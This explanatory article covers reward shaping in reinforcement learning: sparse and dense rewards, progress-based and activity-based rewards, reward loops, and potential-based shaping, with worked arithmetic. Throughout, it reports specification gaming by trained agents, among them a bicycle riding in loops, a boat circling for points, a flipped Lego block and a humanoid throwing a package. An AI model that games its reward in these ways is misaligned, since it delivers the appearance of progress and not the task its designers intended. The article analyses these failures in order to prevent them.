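# Progress-based and activity-based rewards in embodied reinforcement learning

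## Paying for activity and paying for progress

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. When the agent controls a robot's body, real or simulated, the learning is embodied.

A designer who wants a robot to cross a room can reward it for moving or for getting closer to the far wall. The two rewards often produce the same behaviour, but the behaviour differs when the robot can move a lot without getting closer to the wall.

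A few terms recur throughout the subject. The state is the agent's situation at a given step: for a robot, its position, its speed and the angles of its joints. An action is whatever the agent does next, such as a set of motor commands. The policy is the rule, learned in training, by which the agent chooses its next action. An episode is one complete attempt, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards weighted down:

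G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much, while with γ = 1 all rewards count equally. Training maximizes the return rather than any single reward, so rewards that look sensible at every step can still add up to a return that favors behavior nobody wanted.

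### Why designers pay along the way

The most literal reward for a task is 1 for finishing it and 0 for everything else. *Support2Sim* (2026) trains a robot arm on the same tasks under two different rewards, one of which takes this form, giving 1 if the arm has succeeded at the final step and 0 otherwise. Researchers call such a reward sparse. A robot learning from scratch almost never earns it, because its first actions are more or less random. If none of them completes the task, every attempt scores 0, and the learning algorithm can't tell which attempts were better.

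A robot is unlikely to complete a long task by chance. *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated task in which a humanoid robot sets up a ladder, climbs it and changes a light bulb. The task is split into twelve parts and has an overall time limit of 72,000 steps. As a baseline, the paper tests a policy that sends random commands to all 53 joints fifty times a second. The policy got four attempts at each part and completed none of the parts. The robot fell over in ten of the twelve, and the average attempt lasted less than a second.

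Language models have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an effort to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair real software bugs. The training method compares several attempts at the same bug and learns from the differences in their scores. In nearly every group, all the attempts scored zero, so there were no differences to learn from. When the run stopped, about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Starting skill makes a large difference. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a success-only reward was enough for mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often, but it gave little signal on the puzzles Sokoban and FlowFree, where the model began with almost no successes.

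The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. The word "shaping" comes from animal training, and Parr (2024), in lecture slides titled *Shaping*, explains it with a dog that has to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally only for bringing them. The second reward in *Support2Sim* similarly rises as a robot arm approaches an object, lines up with it, grasps it, lifts it, carries it over the goal and lets go. Shaping can be simpler for a robot that only has to travel. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) describes two rewards for a four-legged robot: a sparse reward of 1 once the robot has moved more than 5 units along an axis, and a dense reward proportional to its displacement along that axis.

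Sparse rewards can also work. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation with a reward of −1 for every step and +100 on arrival. It learned more slowly than with a dense reward but ended up performing just as well. *RoboBallet* (2025), on planning for several robot arms at once, avoids shaping by using hindsight experience replay. After a failed attempt, the training program copies the attempt and moves some of the targets to where the arms actually went, so that the copy counts as a success. This did about as well as a carefully tuned shaped reward. Shaping therefore speeds up learning, and on the hardest tasks the agent may not learn anything without it.

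Rewarding progress requires the designer to define what counts as progress, and any such definition is a stand-in for the goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face with much less work than stacking. The best-known example of this problem is a boat in a racing game that circled for points instead of finishing the race.

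A measure of success can also be a stand-in for the intended behavior. In *RDA*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) examined a humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to a target. Under a reward written by Eureka, a system in which a language model drafts and revises reward code, the robot threw the package to the target, and the benchmark counted this as a success. Lee and colleagues attribute the difficulty to making one number encode several competing aims, in this case walking, keeping balance, making contact and pushing smoothly. The package did reach its target, so the throw shows that a reward for progress measures only the progress its designer thought to define.

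### Five positions on a line

An activity-based reward depends on motion, speed, effort or number of actions, regardless of what they achieve. A progress-based reward depends on the net change in how much of the task is done, so the agent loses reward when it loses progress.

The second idea is an old one in robotics. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, Mataric (1996) proposed "progress estimators", functions that give positive or negative reinforcement according to measurable progress towards a specific goal. She tested them on physical robots. Four wheeled robots learned to collect pucks, and two six-legged robots learned to push a long box together towards a light. She argued that, besides speeding up learning, progress estimators reduce thrashing and make it less likely that a robot is rewarded for unsuitable behaviour that reached the goal by luck. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make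 a similar argument in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. They argue that a success signal at the end of an episode doesn't show whether a particular action advanced the task, left it unchanged or undid earlier work, while a progress reward can separate useful behaviour from irrelevant motion.

The simplest version of the contrast is between path length (the total distance travelled) and displacement (the net change in position). Suppose a robot on a line starts at 0 and has to reach 2, but backtracks once, visiting positions 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. With γ = 1, we can compare three rewards that a designer might plausibly write for this task.

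| Move | Distance travelled | Forward steps alone | Net displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 to 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **2** |
| Direct route 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three rewards give the same total on the direct route. On the dithering route, the reward for distance travelled gives twice as much, and each additional trip back to 0 and forward again would add another 2.

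The reward in the middle column is easy to mistake for a progress reward because it rewards only moves towards the goal. It doesn't penalize the step backwards, so the robot is rewarded twice for covering the first unit of ground. Hikers count total ascent in the same way. A walk over several hills can involve far more climbing than the height of the last summit, because the descents aren't subtracted. Advance and retreat can cancel only if the reward penalizes retreat as well as rewarding advance.

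Net displacement also has a weakness, because it gives both routes the same total of 2 even though one is more direct. Discounting or a small penalty for each step would fix this. With γ = 0.9, the direct route has a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the dithering route has a return of 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 1.64. Discounting doesn't fix the other two rewards, however. At the same γ, the dithering route still gets about 3.44 for distance travelled and 2.54 for forward steps, while the direct route gets 1.9 for each.

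With discounting, the rewards also no longer cancel exactly. The loop 0, 1, 0 now gives a return of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 instead of zero. Potential-based shaping removes this remainder by including γ in the reward.

Real tasks seldom lie on a line, but a distance to the goal can play the same part. For the stages of the light-bulb task in which something has to get closer to its target, Bushuyeu and colleagues define progress as

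Φ = (d₀ − d) / d₀

where d₀ is the distance at the start of the episode and d the distance now, and they keep the result between 0 and 1. Each step pays the change in Φ. Suppose the old bulb starts 4 metres from the disposal crate. Carrying it to within 1 metre earns 0.75. Carrying it back out to 3 metres costs 0.5, and the robot is left with 0.25, which is what it would have earned by moving the bulb 1 metre closer and stopping. Holding still pays nothing. Dividing by d₀ makes arrival worth 1 from any starting point, so a lucky start close to the crate brings no advantage.

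### One lap of a circle

Suppose the robot runs one lap of a circle with a radius of 10 metres at a steady 2 metres per second. The lap takes about 31 seconds and covers about 63 metres. A reward equal to speed adds up to about 63 over the lap, while a reward for displacement adds up to 0 because the robot ends where it began.

The total reward for "forward velocity" depends on what forward means. If it means the direction the robot is facing, forward velocity is 2 metres per second all the way round, and the total is again 63, the path length. If it means east, velocity is positive for half the lap and negative for the other half, so the total is 0. If the programmer then sets the negative values to zero, the total is 20, the width of the circle, and the robot can collect it again on the next lap. This last version is the continuous form of the reward in the middle column of the table.

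A reward's name is therefore a poor guide to what it measures, which depends on what the training program adds up. The standard running task in Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, a simulated two-legged runner that many researchers use as a test, rewards velocity at each step, but the total measures displacement. Each step's reward is the change in position along a fixed axis divided by the length of the step, 0.05 seconds, minus a small penalty for large motor commands. Over an episode, forward and backward movements cancel, leaving 20 times the net displacement, minus the penalties. A cheetah that ends up 100 metres ahead receives 2,000 before penalties, however much it moved back and forth. The choice of axes also matters on real robots. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a four-legged robot rewarded for forward velocity in its own frame learned to dive onto its head.

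A reward called "displacement" can also favor a longer route. Suppose the reward at each step is the robot's current distance from the start, instead of the change in that distance. The route 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 then earns a total reward of 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 4, while the direct route earns only 1 + 2 = 3, so the reward again favors taking longer. Rewarding the robot for its position at every step is reasonable if the task is to stay standing, but a poor choice if the task is to reach a destination.

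Displacement does not always capture the task either. A racing car that completes a lap ends where it started, so a reward for displacement gives it 0 for the lap, and progress has to be measured as distance along the course. For a robot instructed to walk at a steady pace until stopped, speed may be the goal. Activity and progress are different sums, and which one a designer should reward depends on the task.

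The arithmetic does not answer the harder questions of when going round in a loop earns more reward than finishing, and whether trained agents actually find such loops. It also does not show whether a designer can add rewards along the way without changing which behaviour is best, or what goes wrong even then. For legged robots, racing cars and navigating robots, a program can compute progress from coordinates. A robot folding a shirt has no such coordinates, so a system has to estimate from camera images how much of the folding is done. A language model that works through a long task by writing text and calling software tools has no position. It can be active, but it is much less clear what it would mean for it to be partway to its goal.

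## When a loop pays more than finishing

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in a loop, earning reward on the half that brought it closer to the goal and losing none on the half that took it back. It could keep earning reward this way for as long as it stayed upright.

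Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the task, but later papers mostly cite the loop. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of fault a "positive reward cycle". A broader name for the behavior is "cyclic exploit", meaning a loop that keeps earning reward without advancing the task.

The balancing stage could not have shown the problem, because riding in circles was as good as riding straight. Randløv (1998) describes this stage in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent received five numbers: the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. None of the five numbers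 gave the bicycle's position, and the only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run the longest ride was 7 metres, and on average the agents fell about 500 times before they could balance for 1,000 seconds.

*Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) reports that the steering stage added a goal 1,000 metres from the start, and that one neural network kept the balance while another steered. A reward for arrival alone would have been very sparse, so it made sense to add some reward along the way. However, the added reward counted movement towards the goal without penalising movement away from it.

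### What one lap is worth

Suppose the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, and the goal is outside the circle. The bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. As with the earlier 10-metre circle, each lap earns 1 point per metre of the circle's diameter, which is 60 points here.

A lap earns the same 60 points whether the circle is 900 metres from the goal or passes just beside it. It earns less only if the goal is inside the circle, in which case the reward is twice the distance between the goal and the circle's centre. A circle centred exactly on the goal earns nothing, because the bicycle never gets any closer.

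One lap is about 188 metres, so circling earns about 0.32 points per metre ridden (exactly 1/π, whatever the radius). Riding straight to the goal earns one point per metre, but only for 1,000 metres. Without discounting, the circling bicycle's total reward passes the direct one's after about 3,140 metres, or nearly 17 laps, and keeps growing.

Discounting favors the direct ride, which yields reward about three times as fast at the start. Let w be the discount weight on a reward received on arrival. The direct ride yields a fraction 1 − w of the return from approaching the goal forever, and circling yields roughly 1/π of it. Circling therefore yields more if w is above about 68%, which for a 200-step trip means γ above about 0.998. Adding a reward for arrival would raise the threshold.

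A reward based on the change in distance can avoid the problem if it subtracts points for retreat at the same rate as it adds them for progress. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this kind of reward for a bicycle robot that performs stunts. Its largest reward term is 200 times the change in the robot's distance from a goal point since the last step. The printed formula subtracts the old distance from the new one, which would reward retreat. This is probably a slip, since the paper's matching term for orientation has a minus sign in front. With the sign corrected, a robot riding the 30-metre circle would gain 12,000 points as it approached the goal point and lose 12,000 as it moved away.

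### How large a prize has to be

Many tasks offer a single prize at the end, and a loop along the way competes with it. Suppose a loop pays c every k steps and the agent can repeat it for ever. If a reward t steps from now has weight γᵗ, the loop is worth

cγᵏ + cγ²ᵏ + cγ³ᵏ + … = cγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

(The return as defined earlier gives the first reward full weight. That multiplies every value here by 1/γ, so it doesn't affect which option is better.)

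With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loop that gives 3 points every 10 steps is worth about 28.4 points if repeated indefinitely. A reward of 100 points for finishing at step 200 is worth 100 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13.4. The agent therefore gets about twice as much discounted reward by staying in the loop, although the reward for finishing is more than thirty times as large as a single reward from the loop.

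In general, a prize P at step T beats the loop only if

P > cγᵏ⁻ᵀ / (1 − γᵏ)

The table shows the prize that this example requires at several values of γ.

| γ | Value of the loop | Weight of a reward at step 200 | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 13.4 | 0.018 | 762 |
| 0.99 | 28.4 | 0.134 | 212 |
| 0.995 | 58.4 | 0.367 | 159 |
| 0.999 | 298 | 0.819 | 364 |
| 0.9999 | 2,998 | 0.980 | 3,059 |

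The prize needed to make finishing worth more than looping is smallest near γ = 0.995. When γ is low, a prize 200 steps away is worth very little, so it has to be larger. When γ is close to 1, the prize keeps most of its value, but the value of an endless loop grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The required prize therefore rises again above 0.995, and no fixed prize is large enough for every γ below 1.

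The comparison also assumes that finishing ends the episode, as it does in many training tasks. If the agent could collect the reward for finishing and then return to the loop, it would have less reason to avoid finishing.

A time limit changes the best policy. Suppose the episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and γ = 1. Finishing at once earns 100 points, and looping until time runs out earns 300. Looping for 800 steps and then finishing earns 340, so the best policy puts off the task until the last moment. With discounting and no time limit, delaying the task like this has no advantage, because the agent faces the same choice after each lap. If one more lap is worth it now, it will be worth it next time too.

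### Small payments, often

For γ close to 1, a loop's value is roughly its reward per step, c/k, divided by 1 − γ. In the example, this gives 0.3 × 100 = 30, close to the exact value of 28.4. A tiny reward can therefore be worth more than a large one if the agent can collect it often enough.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) report that a simulated footballer earned a reward for touching the ball, which seems reasonable because a team needs the ball to score. The footballer learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as it could. Suppose each touch is worth 0.1, the player can touch the ball every second step, and γ = 0.99. Touching the ball forever is then worth about 4.9. If a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, the player earns more by continuing to touch the ball than by scoring, even when the ball is on the goal line. Ng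 and colleagues trace such faults to added rewards that are not differences in a potential, which is a function that assigns a number to each state.

Staying in place is the shortest loop. *CycleRL* (2026), a paper on controlling an autonomous bicycle, gives the agent a constant reward for every step it stays upright, plus rewards for matching a target speed and heading. It weights the speed and heading rewards more heavily than the survival reward so that the agent doesn't learn to stand still.

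The weights matter because riding, though it also collects the survival reward, risks a fall. Suppose standing still is safe and earns s per step, while riding earns s + w, where w is the reward for speed and heading, but carries a 1% chance of a fall at each step. With γ = 0.99, standing still is worth s/0.01, or 100s, and riding is worth (s + w)/0.0199, or about 50(s + w). Riding is therefore better only if w is at least 0.99s, about as much as the survival reward. A beginner that falls more often would need a larger w.

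### A loop on a grid

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested whether trained agents find these loops, using a deliberately simple version of the bicycle problem. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. It can move up, down, left or right, and an episode ends at the goal or after 10,000 steps. The designer's advice is a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues rebuilt the same task in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) and report the reward for reaching the goal as 1.

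By the formula, a direct route of about 40 moves is worth about 33 at γ = 0.99, including the goal, while stepping right and left forever is worth about 50. The agent may be able to do even better, because the advice rewards the choice of action whether or not the agent moves. If the edge of the grid stops the agent, as is common in such tasks, the agent can push against the right-hand edge and receive 1 at every step, for a total of 99. Reaching the goal would have to be worth more than 99 to compete.

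Harutyunyan and colleagues ran 50 agents for 100 episodes each. The agents that received the advice as a plain extra reward got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because they learned that they could collect the most reward by staying away from it. An agent with no advice did better in the long run. The advice to move right or down was correct until the agent reached an edge, but it failed because moving left or up carried no penalty.

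The same paper has a counterexample in the cart-pole task, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The designer's advice rewards the agent for pushing in the direction the pole is leaning. A plain extra reward of this kind did far less damage than on the grid, because the task is to keep going for as long as possible and an endless loop does that. It still distorts the task slightly. Holding the pole perfectly upright earns no extra reward, because the pole isn't leaning to either side, so the agent has a reason to let it wobble.

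Some tasks are loops, such as a patrol that must keep visiting the same places. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) deals with instructions for such tasks, written in a formal logic. A program translates the instruction into a small graph of task stages, in which the agent must keep returning to certain "accepting" stages. The method finds cycles through those stages and rewards the agent for moving along them. Within a cycle, it rewards each move between stages at most once per visit to an accepting stage. Otherwise, the agent could collect the same reward repeatedly by moving back and forth between two early stages, without ever completing a round.

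### Searching a reward for loops

If the task is small, a designer can look for cyclic exploits before training. The designer draws each state as a point and each possible move as an arrow to the next state, labeled with its reward, and leaves out arrows from states that end the episode. A cyclic exploit is a closed path of arrows that has a positive total reward but doesn't advance the task.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a textbook method for finding shortest paths, can find such a path with a small change:

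1. Give every state a score of 0.
2. For each arrow, add its reward to the score of the state where it starts. If the result is higher than the score of the state where it ends, raise that score.
3. Repeat the second step once for each state in the graph.

The scores stop rising before the last round unless some loop has a positive total. If a score is still rising then, following the most recent changes backwards leads to the loop. The grid has about 400 states and 1,600 arrows, so the search takes about 640,000 updates, which a computer does almost instantly.

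This only shows that some loop has a positive total reward. To find the loop with the highest mean reward per step, we can subtract a fixed amount m from the reward on every arrow and search again, raising m until no positive loop remains. The value of m at which this happens is the highest mean. On the grid, a loop that stays clear of the edges has as many moves right as left and as many down as up, so half its moves earn a point and its mean is 0.5. Pushing against an edge has a mean of 1. Dividing these means by 1 − γ gives 50 and 100, very close to the values above.

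A step penalty equal to the mean would cancel the loop. A penalty above 0.5 per move removes the loops in the middle of the grid, but removing the one at the edge takes a penalty above 1. This does no harm on the grid, because only reaching the goal ends an episode early. In a bicycle task, a penalty that large would make the net reward negative for every second of riding, and falling over would be the quickest way for the agent to stop losing reward.

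The search scores a loop by its undiscounted total reward, so a loop that gives +1 and then −1 scores zero, even though its discounted value is slightly positive. Repeating that loop forever is worth only about 0.5, however close γ gets to 1, so it is rarely worth more than a large reward for finishing. But a loop with a positive mean reward will eventually be worth more than any fixed finishing reward as γ approaches 1.

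All of this assumes that each action leads to one known state. If the outcome is partly random, the agent can't choose a closed path, so the search is instead for the policy with the highest average reward. Standard methods exist for this, but they also need the full list of states.

Continuous control has no such list. Balancing and steering a bicycle involve eight numbers, the five that Randløv's agent received plus two for position and one for heading. Dividing each into only 20 ranges gives about 26 billion combinations. The humanoid in the light-bulb task has 53 joints, each with an angle and a speed. Dividing each of those 106 numbers into ten ranges would give 10¹⁰⁶ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

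Dividing the numbers into ranges changes which loops exist, so a faster computer wouldn't be enough. A real bicycle never returns to exactly the same position, speed and lean. It can drift a centimetre on each lap and still earn the same reward, so the search has to count a close match as a return. Wide ranges also create loops that nobody could ride. If the graph groups together slightly different headings, it may join a path into a region to a path out that the bicycle could take only by turning on the spot. The arrows are also unknown until someone runs the simulator, which can try only a small fraction of the possible movements.

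A designer can test particular loops by hand. It takes a few minutes to drive the simulated robot in a circle, rock it back and forth, stand it still and push it against a wall, and the total reward for each can go straight into the formula. Driving in a circle would have been enough to reveal the flaw in the bicycle's reward. Hand tests find only the loops that somebody thought of, while training searches more widely. Training found the loop in the boat race that OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes. But an agent's failure to find a loop so far is weak evidence that there isn't one. The agents on the grid, for example, looked better early in training than at the end.

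## Potential-based shaping: rewards that cancel around a loop

A designer who can't search a reward for loops can instead build one in which loops gain nothing. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, that says how far along the task is. Each move from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of whatever the task itself pays. The γ in this formula has to be the same discount factor that training uses.

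Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding this reward does not change which policies are optimal. This holds for any potential function with bounded values, even one that is badly wrong about the task.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose the agent visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Arriving at s₁ adds γΦ(s₁). Leaving it subtracts Φ(s₁), and since that happens one step later it has weight γ, so the two cancel. The same happens at every state along the way. After n steps, only the two ends remain:

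γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the differences between policies unchanged.

The cancellation happens on each path separately, so it still holds when the outcomes of actions are partly random. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that it also holds for agents that see only part of their surroundings, although the original theorem was about policies that see the full state.

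Suppose the robot on a line from the earlier example uses its position as the potential, with γ = 0.9. Stepping from 0 to 1 earns 0.9. Stepping back earns −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The discounted rewards around the loop sum to zero, whereas rewarding the plain change in position left a surplus of 0.1.

A loop that starts at a higher potential doesn't add up to zero. Going from 2 to 3 and back earns 0.7 and then −1.2, which total −0.38 after discounting. Standing still at 2 for two steps also earns −0.38, because each step there earns −0.2 before discounting. The shaping rewards therefore don't favor going round the loop over waiting.

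### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward can't be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then for some transitions and some original reward, every policy that is optimal with the added reward is suboptimal without it.

A small example shows how to construct such a task. A robot can stand still at 0 or step to 1 and back. The added reward is 1 for a step forward and 0 for anything else, and γ = 0.9. Pacing back and forth forever earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.3. The original task gives a reward of 0.3 for each step that the robot stands still at 0, for a discounted total of 3. Standing still is the best policy for the original task, but with the added reward the robot does better by pacing.

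If the original task gave a reward of 0.6 per step, standing still would have a return of 6 and the added reward would do no harm. The converse shows only that the addition changes the optimal policy in some task. A designer who knows the transitions may be able to show that a particular bonus is harmless, a check that potential-based shaping doesn't need. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives one condition under which a bonus is harmless, which is that its expected value is the same for every action in every state.

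The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about which moves are possible, so it has to cover environments where a robot can jump from one end of a room to the other. It doesn't settle whether other bonuses would be safe for a robot that can only move to neighbouring squares. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) largely closes this gap. It shows that, under a weaker assumption, bounded potential-based shaping is still the only addition to the reward that always preserves the optimal policies. The assumption is roughly that if a state has two possible successors, the designer can't rule out that the agent is able to choose between them.

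### What happens without the γ

The reward in the light-bulb task leaves out the discount factor and is simply the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tests rewards written by language models that also omit the discount factor, and notes that these rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

With γ = 1 the two forms are identical. With γ below 1, collecting the terms for each state gives a total of

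−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

or −Φ(s₀) + (1−γ)ΣγᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁) for short. The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. The second part is therefore a weighted average of the potentials that the agent will visit, with the nearest ones counting most. In effect, the agent receives a wage for staying in high-potential states.

Suppose an agent alternates forever between a low state with Φ = 0 and a high state with Φ = 1, starting in the low state, with γ = 0.9. Under the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), it earns 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729 + …, which is 1/1.9, or about 0.53. Under the correct form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), each move up earns 0.9 and each move down earns −1 one step later, which is discounted to −0.9, so every round trip totals zero.

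| Behavior from the low state | Plain difference | Correct form |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate forever | 0.53 | 0 |
| Move up and stay there | 1 | 0 |

An agent that alternates between moving toward the goal and away from it earns some reward it shouldn't, but it would earn more by moving closer and staying there. The more likely failure is therefore that the agent lingers near the goal or avoids moves that lose progress.

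Suppose the agent starts in the high state and the original task gives a reward of 0.08 for each step that ends in the low state. Moving down and staying there has a return of 0.8, and staying high has a return of 0. The plain difference subtracts 1 for moving down, which lowers that return to −0.2 and makes staying high the better choice. The correct form adds −1 to both returns, so moving down is still better by 0.8.

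The extra return from shaping is an average of potentials, so it can change the difference in return between two policies by at most the range of Φ. A policy whose original return is higher by more than that range still ranks higher after shaping. A one-sided bonus, which rewards progress without penalizing retreat, has no such limit.

*Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) deliberately mismatches the discount factors. It builds the shaping reward with one factor and starts training with a smaller one, which makes the agent follow the potential more closely while it explores. Training then raises the smaller factor until the two match, which restores the original optimum.

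### Shaping as a slope

The energy needed to lift a pack from one mountain hut to another depends on the heights of the huts, not on the path between them. Physicists call a force with this property conservative and describe it as the gradient, or slope, of a potential. The word "potential" in reward shaping comes from this comparison, which Jenner and colleagues made exact. On the same kind of graph used to search for loops, they treated γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as a discounted slope along each arrow, so the return is the sum of the slopes along a path. They proved that endless paths from the same start always have the same return if and only if the reward is the slope of some bounded potential.

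Comparing pairs of two-move routes is an easier test than searching for loops. If two such routes have the same start and end but different total discounted rewards, the reward isn't potential-based.

In the two-state case, an agent that starts in the high state can stay there for two steps or go down and come back up. Under the plain difference, staying earns 0 and the round trip earns −0.1, so the test detects the missing γ. Under the correct form, both earn −0.19. A one-sided bonus fails by more, since from the low state the round trip earns 1 and staying earns 0.

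Jenner and colleagues show that the reward is potential-based if every pair agrees and any two moves out of a state can lead to a common state one move later. Some tasks don't meet the second condition. For example, a robot that knocks over a glass can't reach the states it could have reached if it had left the glass standing.

### Where an episode ends

Most training tasks stop after some number of steps n, which leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the return. This term depends on the agent's final state, so it can change which policy is best.

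Grześ shows this with two end states. End state A gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while end state B gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent is one move away from both, in a state with a potential of 0. It should choose B, but shaping changes the reward to 1,000γ for A and 100 + 10γ for B, so A gives the larger reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. A then yields 0 and B yields 100, as in the original task. If the potential measures progress from 0 to 1, an agent with a potential of 0.95 just before the goal gets −0.95 from shaping on the last step. This only takes back the shaping reward it received on the way, though it can look like a penalty for arriving. The task's own reward makes reaching the goal worthwhile.

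A potential that is the same constant at every ending is also safe if γ = 1, as Grześ proves. With discounting it isn't, because the leftover depends on when the episode ends. Suppose the constant is 100 and γ = 0.99. Falling over at step 10 leaves 90, while finishing the task at step 200 leaves 13. If the reward for finishing is 10, or about 1.4 after discounting, the agent gets a far higher return by falling over.

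Whether episodes can end also explains why a constant bonus per step is harmless in some tasks and harmful in others. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant reward c per step is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). In a task that never ends, this reward doesn't change the optimal policy. If episodes can end, it encourages the agent to prolong them or, when c is negative, to cut them short.

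The advice on the 20 × 20 grid gives a reward of 1 for every move right or down, and this reward contains a bonus of this kind. Away from the edges, it is the sum of a constant 0.5 for every move and a second term that is +0.5 for a move right or down and −0.5 for a move left or up. The second term is a plain difference in potential and nearly cancels around a loop, but the constant 0.5 keeps accumulating until the agent reaches the goal.

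When a time limit cuts off a training episode, Grześ treats the last state as an ending and sets its potential to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the cut-off as an interruption, so the state keeps its potential and the learning algorithm estimates what the agent would have earned by continuing. The leftover potential term is small in their setup, since a reward after 324 steps at γ = 0.99 has a weight of about 0.04.

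### A head start for the learner

Potential-based shaping changes no optimal policy, but it does affect learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that its effect is equivalent to changing the agent's initial Q-values.

Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a certain action in a certain state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every move, the algorithm shifts the estimate for that state and action part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but whose table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. He proved that the same experience changes both tables by the same amounts.

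For example, let γ = 0.9, Φ(s) = 2 and Φ(s′) = 3, and suppose the move from s to s′ earns no task reward. The shaped learner starts with all its estimates at zero. It receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so its estimate for s is 0.7 below its target. The other learner starts with estimates of 2 for s and 3 for s′. It receives no reward, so its target for s is the discounted value of s′, 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and its estimate is also 0.7 too low. If each learner moves its estimate halfway to its target, the estimates become 0.35 and 2.35, which still differ by 2.

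Most methods of choosing an action depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Adding 2 to all of them doesn't affect the choice, so the two learners also behave alike. A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is. Training gradually overwrites the guess, so a wrong one does no permanent harm.

Potential-based shaping can still do temporary harm. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that if initial values are too low, the time an agent needs to reach the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are too high, the agent keeps choosing actions it hasn't tried, and in a task without randomness the time grows only polynomially.

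The best potential would be the true optimal return from each state. Ng and colleagues show that with this potential, the shaped task has an optimal value of zero everywhere, and the agent only has to learn which action is best at each step. They tested an approximation in a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. It was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential, and report that potentials like these can cut learning time substantially.

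### Scaling and shifting a potential

Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent starts with the wrong Q-values. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25 × 25 grid the true optimal return as its potential. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at zero, but it hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or at 1.
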